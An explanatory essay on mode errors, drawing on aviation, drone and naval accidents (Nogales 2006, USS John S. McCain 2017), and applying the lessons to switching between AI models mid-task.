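# Switching between AI models in the middle of a task, and the risk of mode errors

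## What a mode error is and why changing AI models can cause one

Switching AI models in the middle of a task means giving the rest of the task to a different model. A programmer may move from a fast, cheap model to a slower and stronger one when a bug is hard to fix. A router, software that decides which AI model answers a request, may make the same change without anyone's approval. Some combat aircraft have changed their autonomy software in flight. Switching can help because models have different strengths, so the best one for the first half of a task may be a poor choice for the second. The danger is that the person in charge carries on as if the old model were still in use.

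Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, call that mistake a mode error. They have studied it for more than forty years, first in text editors and later in cockpits, on ships and at drone control stations. Most of their evidence concerns machines far more predictable than an AI model, so applying it to AI requires some care.

### The basic terms

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. On some airliners, for example, the pilot can tell the autopilot to descend either at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed, and enters either number in the same display. In the angle mode, 2.5 means a slope of 2.5 degrees, or roughly 600 feet per minute at landing speed. In the vertical speed mode, nearly the same digits mean 2,500 feet per minute, about four times as fast.

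A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the mode that is actually active. For example, a pilot sets the autopilot for a gentle descent, but the plane descends steeply because the autopilot is in a different mode than the pilot thinks. Mode awareness is knowing which mode is active and what the system will do in it, which lets the pilot predict the descent before touching the knob. Situation awareness is broader and means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A pilot who knows the autopilot's mode may still lack situation awareness if they haven't seen a mountain ahead.

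Workload is the mental effort a task requires. Researchers measure it by ratings, performance on a second task, or physiological signals. A pilot's workload jumps when air traffic control changes the runway shortly before landing. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves and where it fails. It can be wrong, as when some pilots believe that the autopilot always takes its target altitudes from the flight plan. Calibrated trust means relying on a system to the degree that it is reliable for the task at hand. For example, a pilot might leave the cruise to the autopilot but take over in conditions it handles badly.

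The autopilot example is close to a real accident, the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. Endsley (2000) lists the crash among surprises with automation, as a possible mode awareness error in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. According to the accident report, cited in Rosenkrans's *Autoflight Audit* (2008), the crew descended steeply because they believed the autopilot was in a different vertical mode from the one they had selected.

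### From text editors to cockpits

The psychologist Donald Norman included mode errors in a general theory of slips, which are actions a person performs without intending them. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. On his account, a person makes a mode error when they misclassify the situation and then do the right thing for the situation they think they are in. The name came from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who typed the word "edit" in command mode erased the whole manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the damage. Mode errors are hard to catch because the person carries out the action correctly. Norman argued that people detect a slip only when feedback shows a difference between what they expected and what happened.

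Larry Tesler, one of the computer scientists behind cut and paste, spent much of his career removing modes from software. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* (2012), he repeats his 1981 definition of a mode as a state of the interface that lasts for some time, is not tied to any one object, and serves only to determine how the program interprets what the user types or clicks. He also cites a 1981 comparison of text editors, in which experienced users of Gypsy, a nearly modeless editor he helped build, completed benchmark tasks in two-thirds of the time taken by experienced users of an older, heavily moded editor. The two editors differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of modes. Tesler accepted modes in drawing programs, where choosing a tool is like picking up a brush, provided the program shows the current mode where the user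 is almost certain to be looking.

Jef Raskin, who began Apple's Macintosh project, defined modes partly by the user's attention. According to *Modes*, a page of DePaul University course notes, he considered an interface modal for a given gesture when its response depends on the current state and that state "is not the user's locus of attention". By this definition, Caps Lock is a mode only when the typist isn't thinking about it. Raskin extended the argument to whole programs in *Applications Abolished*, a section of his book on interface design. A command that works in one application may do nothing in another, so users have to know which application is active, and they cannot reliably know this while their attention is on their work. The same argument applies, with little change, to AI models.

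A text editor of that period changed mode only when its user did something. An airliner's autopilot can also change mode because the aircraft has reached a preset altitude, or because the software is keeping it out of an unsafe state. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, whose work on cockpits centred on this problem, argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that flexible automation demands more of pilots. They have to know more about the system, choose the mode that suits the situation, and keep track of which mode is active. In a simulator experiment from that line of research, twenty airline pilots had to abort a takeoff. Thirteen did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, and only four managed the automation entirely correctly. One of those four was following the standard procedure and did not understand what the automation was doing.

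Pilots are especially likely to lose track of modes they did not select. Before an A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot selected a lower altitude at a moment when doing so also triggered a mode called open descent, which set the engines to idle. The crew noticed ten seconds before impact. In Johnson and Pritchett's *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995), twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches in the angle mode, and on one approach an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode instead. Ten of the twelve failed to detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had strayed well off its path. Rosenkrans cites a 1995 simulator experiment, possibly the same one, in which 11 of 12 pilots failed to detect the problem even though the display showed every mode change normally. He also reports an estimate by Boeing researchers that pilots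 miss 30 to 40 per cent of the changes on the mode display, although a green box appears briefly around each one.

Pilots may be at risk of mode errors even with modes they select themselves. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment in which twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an hour-long simulated flight while researchers tracked their eye movements and inserted false mode indications. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They often missed automatic mode changes and often failed to verify modes they had selected by hand. Selecting a mode helps by giving a pilot a reason to expect it, but the selection may not have worked.

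### Who should make the change

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does instead of the person. The operator changes the mode or level of adaptable automation, while adaptive automation changes its own, for example when the operator's performance drops. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) groups both under flexible autonomy. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe adaptive systems as ones that change their behaviour to meet users' changing needs, often without explicit instructions, and classify what can trigger a change.

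The main argument for leaving the change to the operator is that the operator knows the goal, including parts that no sensor records. An autopilot has no access to the captain's private decision to divert, and a router receives a request without the reason for it. An operator who makes the change also knows it happened, which removes the worst feature of the cockpit surprises.

However, choosing takes effort, and the need to choose often comes at the busiest moments. In the cockpit studies, the demands of managing modes were concentrated in phases such as the final approach, when pilots have the least attention to spare. To cope, pilots with little experience of automated cockpits used one familiar mode in almost all circumstances, even when another would have worked better. An operator under pressure may do the same with a menu of AI models, and would then get no benefit from having the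 menu.

The evidence is mixed on whether the system or the operator should start a switch. *Teaming with Technology* (2025), a meta-analysis, finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. It also finds that trust can erode when a drop in performance triggers a switch that is opaque or badly timed, but holds up better when users can see the change and quickly override it. So who starts the switch may matter less than whether the operator can see it and reverse it. Giving people a choice does not always help, either. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that people used an automated system more accurately when they had more information about it, but that letting them choose the amount was no better than a fixed setting. That experiment let people control the display, not the automation itself.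 The RoboFlag experiments, in which people directed teams of simulated robots, test operator choice more directly.

### Two mental models for one job

Changing AI models is more like moving to another workstation than pressing an autopilot button, and the most useful account of such a move comes from NATS, the British air traffic service. *Mode-Switching in Air Traffic Control* (Berkes and Aulet, 2019) defines mode switching as using more than one mental model to perform the same task. At the NATS centre in Prestwick, some controllers use electronic flight strips for lower airspace and a system called iTEC for upper airspace. iTEC predicts conflicts between aircraft and presents them for the controller to resolve, but with the strips, the controller has to find the conflicts. One controller described moving from the automated system to the manual one and waiting for a prompt to show a conflict,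 before realising that no prompt would come.

That controller knew which system was running but was still relying on an expectation that only the old system justified. For AI models, this may be the more instructive kind of failure, because knowing the name of the new model does nothing to prevent it.

Berkes and Aulet distinguish change-related switching from in-service switching. Change-related switching happens while an organisation is developing something new. For example, a controller spent half a shift testing a procedure in the simulator and then used it by mistake on live traffic. An analyst who tries out a new AI model in the morning and returns to the approved one after lunch is in a similar position. In-service switching happens between systems that are both in live use, such as several approved models that an analyst moves among all day. This allows more practice but also creates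 more chances for error.

Mode errors are more likely when systems resemble each other. Almost all the controllers whom NATS staff asked about mode-switching problems admitted to having tried to use the mouse the iTEC way on the other system, though they had first answered "Of course not!" because the systems were completely different. In 2011, the first officer of a Boeing 737-700 tried to unlock the cockpit door for the captain and operated the rudder trim instead. The aircraft rolled upside down and lost 6,300 feet before he recovered it. Investigators noted that the trim control was similar in position, shape, size and operation to the door lock on the earlier 737 model he had first flown. The resemblance can be even closer in chat interfaces, where the box in which the user types is often identical whichever model is behind it.

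NATS gives controllers checklists of the differences between systems, limits how often they switch, and requires breaks in between. The account is good evidence for the kinds of mistake that occur, but it includes no error rates, so we can infer little from it about how well the remedies work.

### Why a change of model is a change of mode

Suppose a user has spent the morning with a model that always requires approval before it deletes a file. The user then switches to a faster model that deletes without approval, and types "clean up this folder", expecting a list of files to approve. Instead, the new model deletes the files, and the user loses work. The active model is a state of the system that determines how the system responds to a given input, and the user gave an instruction that was right for the state they had in mind but wrong for the one they were in.

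Raskin's definition also fits, because the user's attention is on the folder. Tesler's fits less well, because his modes only interpret input, whereas an AI model also does the work. Switching models therefore replaces both what interprets the input and what does the work. This is a bigger change than the mode changes Tesler fought against, though it may look smaller on the screen.

In the aviation literature that Rosenkrans reviews, mode errors arise in two ways. A crew may be wrong about which mode is active, or they may not understand how the automation behaves in a certain mode. If a system switches AI models silently, users may likewise be wrong about which model is active. When users make the switch themselves, poor understanding is probably the bigger problem, because they can easily read the model's name but learn almost nothing from it about what the model will do.

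### Where the comparison strains

An autopilot mode has specified behaviour, with rules that an engineer could write down. Boeing researchers put the number of modes on a typical airliner in 2004 at about 25. Rosenkrans describes a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins that built a software model of a simplified flight guidance system and explored combinations of its modes mathematically. Even a partial analysis found hidden modes and pilot inputs that the system ignored. Specified behaviour can therefore still surprise people, but someone can in principle find and list the surprises.

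Nobody can produce such a list for two language models. They differ in how they interpret an ambiguous request, when they stop to ask, how they handle a long document, which facts they get wrong, and in many other ways that no one has thought to test. Many of these differences are statistical. For example, one model might skip a step in 2% of runs and another in 9%. Developers document only a small part of these differences. The same model may also answer the same request differently each time, so a single odd reply is poor evidence that the model has changed.

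The conversation itself adds another hidden state. *Modes Are Still Harmful*, an unsigned essay from the Raskin Center, points out that a chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the exchange. It calls this "not quite a mode in Raskin's original sense" but similar in its effect. A user who gets a strange answer may therefore be unable to tell whether the model or the accumulated context changed.

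This weakens the usual remedies. Mumaw wanted pilots to have a "simple but complete" mental model of their automation, but users can't form a complete mental model of an AI model. The NATS checklists start from the known differences between two systems, and most differences between AI models are unknown. Calibrated trust does not transfer either, because a user who has learned that one model is reliable on contracts has learned little about the next one. Errors are also harder to detect. Norman thought that catching a slip required a discrepancy. An aircraft that descends too fast soon produces one, but a fluent and slightly wrong summary may not produce one until someone acts on it.

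AI models are in one respect easier to switch between than autopilot modes, because they accept ordinary language and two good models will both return something usable for a large share of everyday requests. Unlike an autopilot, a language model will also sometimes flag an input that makes no sense. Mode errors with AI models are therefore probably common but mostly mild, with the serious ones concentrated where a model can delete, send, buy or steer without confirmation. The cockpit studies cannot confirm this guess because they measured a different kind of machine.

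### Kinds of switch

Switches differ in who starts them and in what the operator is likely to get wrong afterwards.

| Switch | Who starts it | Does the operator know? | Likely false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing another model from a menu | The operator | Yes | The new model works like the old one |
| Routing | Software | Only if the screen shows it | The same model is still answering |
| An update under an unchanged name | The model's provider | Perhaps, from a notice | Earlier experience still applies |
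| Moving to another workstation | The operator or a colleague | Usually | The settings came along |

Announcing a mode change is weaker protection than it seems. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends an attention-getting signal when an armed autopilot mode engages, such as a box that flashes for about ten seconds, but Boeing's figures suggest that pilots miss many changes marked by a box. Tesler's condition that the current mode should appear where the user is already looking is stricter and probably better. In a chat, that means next to the reply rather than in a menu at the top of the window.

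The risk also depends on what carries over. The new model may receive the conversation, files, standing instructions and permissions, or only some of these. The user's habits and trust carry over whether or not they should. Trouble is likely when the user keeps the same habits but the new model lacks the old instructions. For example, they may assume that "never delete anything without asking" still applies to a model that never received it. Even a complete transfer has a drawback, because nothing in the uninterrupted conversation reminds the user that the model has changed.

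### When a switch pays

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. A switch pays when

p·g − (1−p)·h > c + e·L

Here p is the chance of choosing the better model, g is the gain from doing so, and h is the loss from a wrong choice. On the other side, c is the switch cost (the extra time or error that follows a change of task, strategy or tool), e is the chance of a mode error, and L is the loss from such an error. The following numbers are invented.

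Let p be 0.7, g 10, h 5, c 1, e 0.05 and L 40. The expected benefit of the choice is 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. Switching and the expected loss from mode errors take away 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves a net gain of 2.5. Suppose the operator is in a hurry and e rises to 0.15. The expected loss from mode errors rises from 2 to 6, and the net result is −1.5. The switch now does more harm than good on average, even though the operator is just as likely to pick the better model. The break-even point is an e of about 0.11. At an e of 0.15, the operator would have to pick the better model 80 per cent of the time to break even. Haste probably lowers p as well, so the net result of a hurried switch would probably be worse than −1.5.

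The same formula can be applied to the dispute between adaptable and adaptive automation. Suppose a router picks the better model 80 per cent of the time (p = 0.8) and requires no effort from the operator (c = 0), but switches silently (e = 0.15). Its net gain is 1, less than the unhurried operator's 2.5. If a clear label next to each reply lowered e to 0.10, with p unchanged, the router's net gain would rise to 3, more than the operator's.

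L probably varies more between settings than any other term. Someone who gets a bad paragraph from the wrong model can delete it and ask again, but the pilot who switched control consoles while flying a Predator drone over Arizona in 2006 had no comparable way to undo a mistake.

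## The Nogales drone crash of 2006

Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, lost engine power over southern Arizona and glided into a hillside near the town of Nogales. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it under contract. According to Guzzetti and Schulze (2008), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, this was the first crash of an uncrewed aircraft formally investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The investigators found no fault in the engine. The pilot had moved control from one console to another, and a lever on the second console was in a position that shut off the fuel.

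### What happened in the control station

The pilot flew the aircraft from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles side by side. He sat at one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the aircraft's camera from the other. The pilot had already flown for two hours that evening, and he took over again from a colleague at 3:00 am. Soon afterward, a screen on his console went blank, then came back with frozen data. He decided to move control to the camera console, which the system allowed. The agent gave up the seat and left the station.

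The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reproduces the five-item emergency checklist for this move. The first two items were to turn on the stability system and set the ignition to "hot". The other three were to match levers on the new console to those on the old one. The pilot said he had checked the stability system and the ignition, but he did not open the checklist. He did not match the levers, and told investigators that he had been in a "hurry".

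The checklist also called for a pilot in each seat during the switch, and the border agency expected the avionics technician, who was in the room, to help as co-pilot. Neither happened. The pilot instead phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp. The agency had allowed this pilot to fly only with an instructor in the station.

The pilot transferred control at 3:32:57. Four seconds later, an engine-out warning appeared on one of the lower displays. He noticed the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and he told the technician that the second console had locked up too. They decided to cut the radio link so that the aircraft would follow a stored route by itself, and the technician switched off the ground transmitter. The recorded data end at 3:35:03, just over two minutes after the transfer. The instructor arrived shortly after the technician cut the link,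 looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions.

By then it was too late to correct them. The stored route began with a climb to 15,000 feet, which the aircraft could not make with its engine off. To save its battery, the aircraft had also shut down the satellite link that its automatic ignition needed. It was not programmed to reopen the fuel valve by itself. It sank below the station's line of sight, where the crew could not restore the radio link, and hit the ground at about 3:50.

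With the fuel valve closed, cutting the link removed the crew's best chance of saving the aircraft. It would have been a sensible response if both consoles had frozen and the engine had still been running.

### One lever with two jobs

The crash involved a control called the condition lever. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains that the lever's function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

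| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris wider |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris where it is |
| Aft | Feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which was harmless while the other console flew the aircraft. When the pilot transferred control, the lever was still in the middle, but that position now stopped the engine.

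Carrigan, Long and colleagues call this mode confusion in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*. It also fits the earlier definition of a mode error, though it is an unusual case because nobody moved the lever wrongly. The lever was set correctly for the camera, and the pilot never touched it. His error was to transfer control as if the second console were already set up for flying. Mode errors of this kind are hard to notice because the operator has no wrong movement to remember.

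The pilot's experience probably made the error more likely. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. On the Predator A, he could switch consoles without thinking about that lever. He had also missed five of the 32 events in his conversion training, including the one on handing over control in the air. General Atomics had no Predator B simulator for him to practise in.

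### Why the pilot could not find the fault

The pilot's usual console showed engine readings on its head-up display, the screen at eye level, and turned them red when they fell below normal. The camera console's head-up display normally left them out because a camera operator does not need them. After the switch, the pilot therefore had no flight graphics where he was used to seeing them.

The engine warning appeared lower down, among a mass of other data and several other highlighted warnings, in no order of urgency. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant that they had lost the satellite link. He may have been right, but the aircraft dropped the link because the engine had stopped.

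The pilot also had a plausible but wrong explanation, that the second console had failed too. The first had just frozen, and the second had a blank head-up display and an aircraft that seemed not to respond. Johnson and Shea (2008), in *The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, point out that technicians had dealt with earlier lockups by swapping circuit cards between the consoles, which made a second failure more likely. They had done so before this flight. The NTSB objected to the practice because it could move an unresolved fault to the backup console.

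The second console was in fact working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure. Pushing the lever forward may have been enough, because with the lever there and the engine control in automatic, the system normally restarted the engine once the propeller slowed below 1,488 revolutions per minute. But the crew had only about two minutes to work this out before they cut the link.

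### The Coast Guard's warning in 2004

A very similar shutdown had happened in July 2004, during a US Coast Guard test flight of an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B. Williams (2006) describes it in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, based on what observers told him. The left console malfunctioned, and the crew switched to the right one. As it came online, the engine stopped, apparently because a fuel control on that console was in the wrong position. The pilot used his checklist to restart the engine and climbed back to his original altitude.

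That crew made much the same mistake as the Nogales pilot but recognised that the engine had stopped. Williams's report came out the same month as the Nogales crash, too late to serve as a warning. He found problems with the transfer of control in almost every uncrewed system he reviewed, and in most of the mishaps the receiving crew did not know how the system was set.

In one of his cases, a US Army crew sent a command to stop the engine of a Shadow drone that had been damaged on landing, but the drone's broken antenna never received it. The same control station then took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land. Because the software had received no acknowledgement of the old command, it sent that command to the second drone, which crashed. Matching the levers would not have prevented this, because the cause was a command still pending in the software.

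### Was the checklist or the design to blame?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the lack of an instructor in the station. It listed the unresolved lockups, poor maintenance and weak oversight as associated factors. Yet in the same letter, it found that giving one lever two functions could be unsafe if the pilot did not follow procedure. The first of its 22 recommendations was to modify the system to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. Others called for distinct warnings in order of urgency, a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight link, an end to the lockups, better emergency training and a backup pilot.

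Carrigan and colleagues criticise the board for concentrating on operator error, which they see as a likely result of bad design and poor management. This is a reasonable criticism of the board's statement of cause, but it is somewhat unfair as a criticism of the recommendations, many of which concern the machine and the organisations around it. The checklist would have worked if the pilot had followed it, but two crews had now shut down an engine in the same way in less than two years, which suggests that the design made the mistake easy to make.

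Frequent lockups also made an emergency procedure feel routine. A log in the station had recorded 16 lockups since mid-December, including two just before this flight, and staff usually cleared them by turning the power off and on. Guzzetti and Schulze, both NTSB officials, asked why such lockups were possible when nobody would tolerate them in a crewed aircraft's cockpit.

Checklists also take attention. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Distracted by Checklist Caused MQ-9 Crash* describes a pilot who was taking over another Predator B, which the military calls the MQ-9. He was so "preoccupied with the handover checklist" that he failed to recognise warnings of a stall. A checklist is still worth having, but it is a poor final safeguard against a mistake people make when rushed.

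### The proposed interlock

An interlock prevents an action until certain conditions hold. After the crash, designers proposed one that would block a transfer between the consoles while their levers were in different positions. At Nogales, it would have prevented the switch until the pilot pushed the condition lever forward. Carrigan and colleagues recommended the same lockout, with a warning. Williams had suggested going further, with "yoked" stations that automatically match the receiving station's settings to the sending station's.

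Either device would need a reliable record of the old settings, which a frozen console might not supply. An interlock that refused every doubtful transfer could leave the pilot stuck at the frozen console. A better interlock would compare the levers on the new console with the last commands the aircraft had accepted. If it refused a transfer, it would show the pilot which control did not match and then allow an override.

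It is unclear whether General Atomics fitted the interlock. In October 2007, the NTSB could not assess the change because the company and the border agency had not released the design details. Concannon, who worked for General Atomics, and Worrells later reported in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that the company had changed software and hardware to eliminate accidental shutdowns. In their 2012 survey, 34 of 39 crew members agreed that their aircraft had measures to prevent such shutdowns. Some protection was therefore probably in place by 2012, but the article does not describe the measures, so they may not have included this interlock.

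The same crew members were less satisfied with the rest of the station. Only 24 agreed that the audible warnings were adequate, and 13 that the controls reflected modern human-factors engineering.

Later U.S. Air Force accidents show that such an interlock could miss serious errors. Calibration determines which command a lever position sends, so two levers can be in the same position and send different commands. In 2012, an MQ-9 crashed in Nevada after its station was set up with the wrong throttle settings during a changeover from an older type of aircraft. Investigators found that the pilot had not run the configuration checklists before taking control. In November 2015, a generator failed on another MQ-9, and a backup station that had not been calibrated for that type took over. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the aircraft went into reverse thrust and stalled. Its crew eventually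 had to crash it deliberately in an unpopulated area.

### A different lever error at Syracuse

In June 2020, an MQ-9 crashed shortly after taking off from Syracuse, New York. The pilot meant to move the flap lever but pulled the condition lever instead, which cut off the fuel. The result was the same as at Nogales, but this was a selection error, because the pilot took hold of the wrong lever rather than mistaking what the condition lever did in that mode.

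A transfer interlock would not have helped at Syracuse, because nobody was transferring control. The remedies there are to move the levers further apart, shape them differently, or add a guard that the pilot must lift before cutting the fuel. None of these would have helped at Nogales, where the pilot never touched the lever. Clicking the wrong AI model in a menu is a selection error, which clearer labels may prevent. Labels help much less when a user picks the intended model but expects it to behave like the previous one.

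### Switching because the first system failed

The Nogales pilot had good reason to switch to the other console because his own had frozen. In the earlier formula, p, the chance of choosing the better system, was close to 1. Nearly all the danger came from e, the chance of a mode error, which his hurry increased.

He probably had more time than he felt he had. The aircraft's altitude, speed and heading holds were on, and its engine was running normally. It could not have flown straight for long in a corridor about 15 nautical miles wide, but five checklist items take less than a minute. A short check before switching is usually worth the delay when the first system has failed but the process it controls is still stable. The check is less likely to be worth the delay when the process itself is failing, as it was after the generator failure in 2015.

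A backup is also likely to be still set up for its last job. The camera console was correctly set up for a camera operator, and a fallback AI model may likewise be configured for some other task. Suppose a company's main model goes down halfway through a database migration, and a fallback takes over with permissions left over from a test in which deleting records was harmless. Before the fallback continues, someone should check those permissions, the standing instructions, the last completed step and any commands still waiting to run.

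Software could make most of these checks automatically and block deletions until the settings match, while still letting the fallback read files. It could not check whether the two models interpret an instruction the same way. A person should therefore approve the first few actions after the switch, and staff should not assume that a strange result is another symptom of the outage.

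## The USS John S. McCain collision of 2017

The whole bridge team of the USS John S. McCain lost track of what their controls would do, as the pilot at Nogales had. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer turned left into the path of the Alnic MC, a tanker it was overtaking in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48. The trouble began when the captain tried to ease a busy sailor's workload by moving throttle control to a second console. Steering control moved too, by accident, and the crew thought the steering had failed. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the crew could have steered the ship throughout.

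### Two ways to steer by hand

The Navy replaced the McCain's traditional controls with a touch-screen system in 2016. Sailors could steer from several stations on the bridge or from aft steering, an emergency station at the rear of the ship. Usually one sailor steered and set the speed from a station called the helm. When the work got heavy, a second sailor could take over the throttles at the lee helm, the station beside it.

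*Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, describes two modes in which the crew could steer by hand. In computer-assisted manual, the usual mode, steering orders went through a computer. In backup manual, they went from the wheel to the rudder through analogue circuits.

The modes also had different rules for moving control between stations. In computer-assisted manual, the sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering moved, which guarded against accidental transfers. Backup manual had no such safeguard, and any station could take the steering without the agreement of the station in control. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that the designers wanted sailors elsewhere to be able to take over at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

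The captain chose backup manual mode because he distrusted the computer. The system had raised more than 60 alerts that month, mostly about steering and mostly false, and he was taking the ship to Singapore partly to have technicians examine it. At about 4:36 am, after another false alarm, he ordered the switch to backup manual. Gizmodo reported that he told the NTSB other destroyer captains commonly did the same and that his crew was "more comfortable" in this mode.

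His distrust was understandable. He knew which mode was active and why he wanted it, but he did not know how it changed the rules for transferring control. The manual on board was three years out of date, and the Navy had not fully grasped the danger either.

### The transfer at 5:20

Shortly before the accident, the regular helmsman wanted to get breakfast, and a junior sailor who had steered the ship only six times before took his place. At 5:19, the captain saw the junior sailor struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time, and ordered the crew to split the two jobs. The regular helmsman took the lee helm instead of going to eat. He later said he had not slept the night before.

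The crew had rarely practised this transfer, and they had to transfer the throttle for each of the ship's two propeller shafts separately. The sailor supervising both stations reached over to the helm's screen and transferred the port throttle. Before he could transfer the starboard one, the helmsman reported that he had lost steering.

The steering had moved to the lee helm at 5:20:39. According to Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*, the steering mode changed to computer-assisted manual at the same moment, probably because the lee helm could steer only through the computer. Nobody has established who pressed which controls. All three sailors at the consoles denied touching anything that would have moved the steering, but the NTSB thought that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of it.

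The crew's picture of the controls was now wrong in several ways.

| Control | What the captain wanted | What the system was doing just after 5:20:39 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | At the helm | At the lee helm |
| Port throttle | At the lee helm | At the lee helm |
| Starboard throttle | At the lee helm | Still at the helm |
| Link between the throttles | On | Off |

The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to offset a current. When steering control moved to another station, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to drift left. He turned the wheel, but the ship did not respond. Each sailor's screen named the station in control in a small box of green text, a little larger than 12-point type, but neither sailor noticed it.

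### One throttle instead of two

The throttles are normally "ganged", or linked, so that moving either one changes the speed of both shafts. The transfer unlinked them. The lee helmsman eventually got control of the starboard throttle too, and remembered ticking a box to relink the throttles, but the system's records show that they stayed unlinked.

Just after 5:22, the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman lowered the port throttle. The port shaft's ordered speed fell to 44 revolutions per minute, while the starboard shaft's stayed at 87. The uneven thrust pushed the ship harder to the left. According to the Singapore investigators, the ship's rate of turn rose from about 0.2 degrees per second to 0.5 a minute later.

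This was a mode error in the strict sense. Lowering one throttle slows the ship when the throttles are linked, but turns it when they are not. The error was also very hard to diagnose because the crew already had an explanation for the turn. The captain saw an indicator showing the rudder at zero and could not understand why the ship was swinging left. He and his second in command concentrated on the steering, which had given many alarms before. The frozen console at Nogales misled its pilot in much the same way.

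### Control moves to the stern

An officer ordered the sailors at aft steering to take over, and they did so at 5:23:01 by pressing a large red button. The helm had a red button too, and each button transferred steering to its own station. Many of the crew believed that the button on the bridge sent steering to the stern. Miller and colleagues report that a sailor on the bridge pressed it for that reason and accidentally took the steering back. Aft steering regained it at 5:23:27. Professional Mariner, however, says that nobody ever pressed the bridge button. The accounts agree that nobody pressed it when the helmsman first reported the problem. The NTSB believed that pressing it then would probably have prevented the collision.

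The transfer to the stern also turned the rudder hard to the left. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the aft station was already set to 33 degrees left without the sailor there knowing, and the rudder followed that setting when he took control. If this is correct, the problem resembles the mismatched lever at Nogales. The Singapore investigators instead say that the crew turned the rudder to 33 degrees left to test it and did not centre it afterwards.

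The published accounts do not settle whether the cause was a leftover rudder setting or a careless test of the rudder, and the remedy depends on which it was. Matching the rudder setting before the transfer would fix the problem of a leftover setting. If the cause was a careless test, crews would need a rule about how far, and in which direction, to turn the rudder when another ship is close.

The aft crew then steered right and nearly stopped the turn, but the tanker struck the destroyer's left side at 5:23:58, three minutes and 19 seconds after steering had moved to the lee helm. One sleeping compartment flooded in less than a minute. Two of the 12 sailors inside escaped.

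### The safety board and the Navy on the cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The contributing factors it named were the crew's loss of situation awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedures for lost steering, and the use of backup manual mode, which allowed one station to take over the steering by accident.

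The board addressed screen design in its 27 findings, which PassageMaker reprints, but not in that statement of cause. It found that the touch-screen system made the crew's errors more likely, and that the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The McCain's crew lacked adequate instructions, whereas the Nogales pilot had a checklist but did not open it.

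The Navy at first placed more of the blame on the people aboard. Its 2017 report, quoted in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), attributed the collision mainly to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It named poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor. The captain and the chief petty officer responsible for training the helmsmen both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer had received at most an hour of training on the system.

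As the Navy said, the crew did not understand the console. But the Navy had installed it, written the instructions and set the training, so the crew's lack of understanding is a weak reason to treat the accident as mainly a failure of discipline. A later Navy review found "known vulnerabilities" in how the system shifted steering and thrust. The Naval Safety Command's account now lists the system's design, the transfer procedures and Navy oversight among the failures.

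The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. That mode requires two people to agree to a transfer, but captains had been avoiding it because they found it too complex and did not trust it. If the Navy does not also fix the false alarms, some captains will probably find reasons to call a situation an emergency.

### The return to physical throttles

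In August 2019, the Navy announced it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers with touch-screen controls. Sailors surveyed after the accident had overwhelmingly preferred physical throttles. An admiral quoted in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) said the Navy had made the controls "just overly complex".

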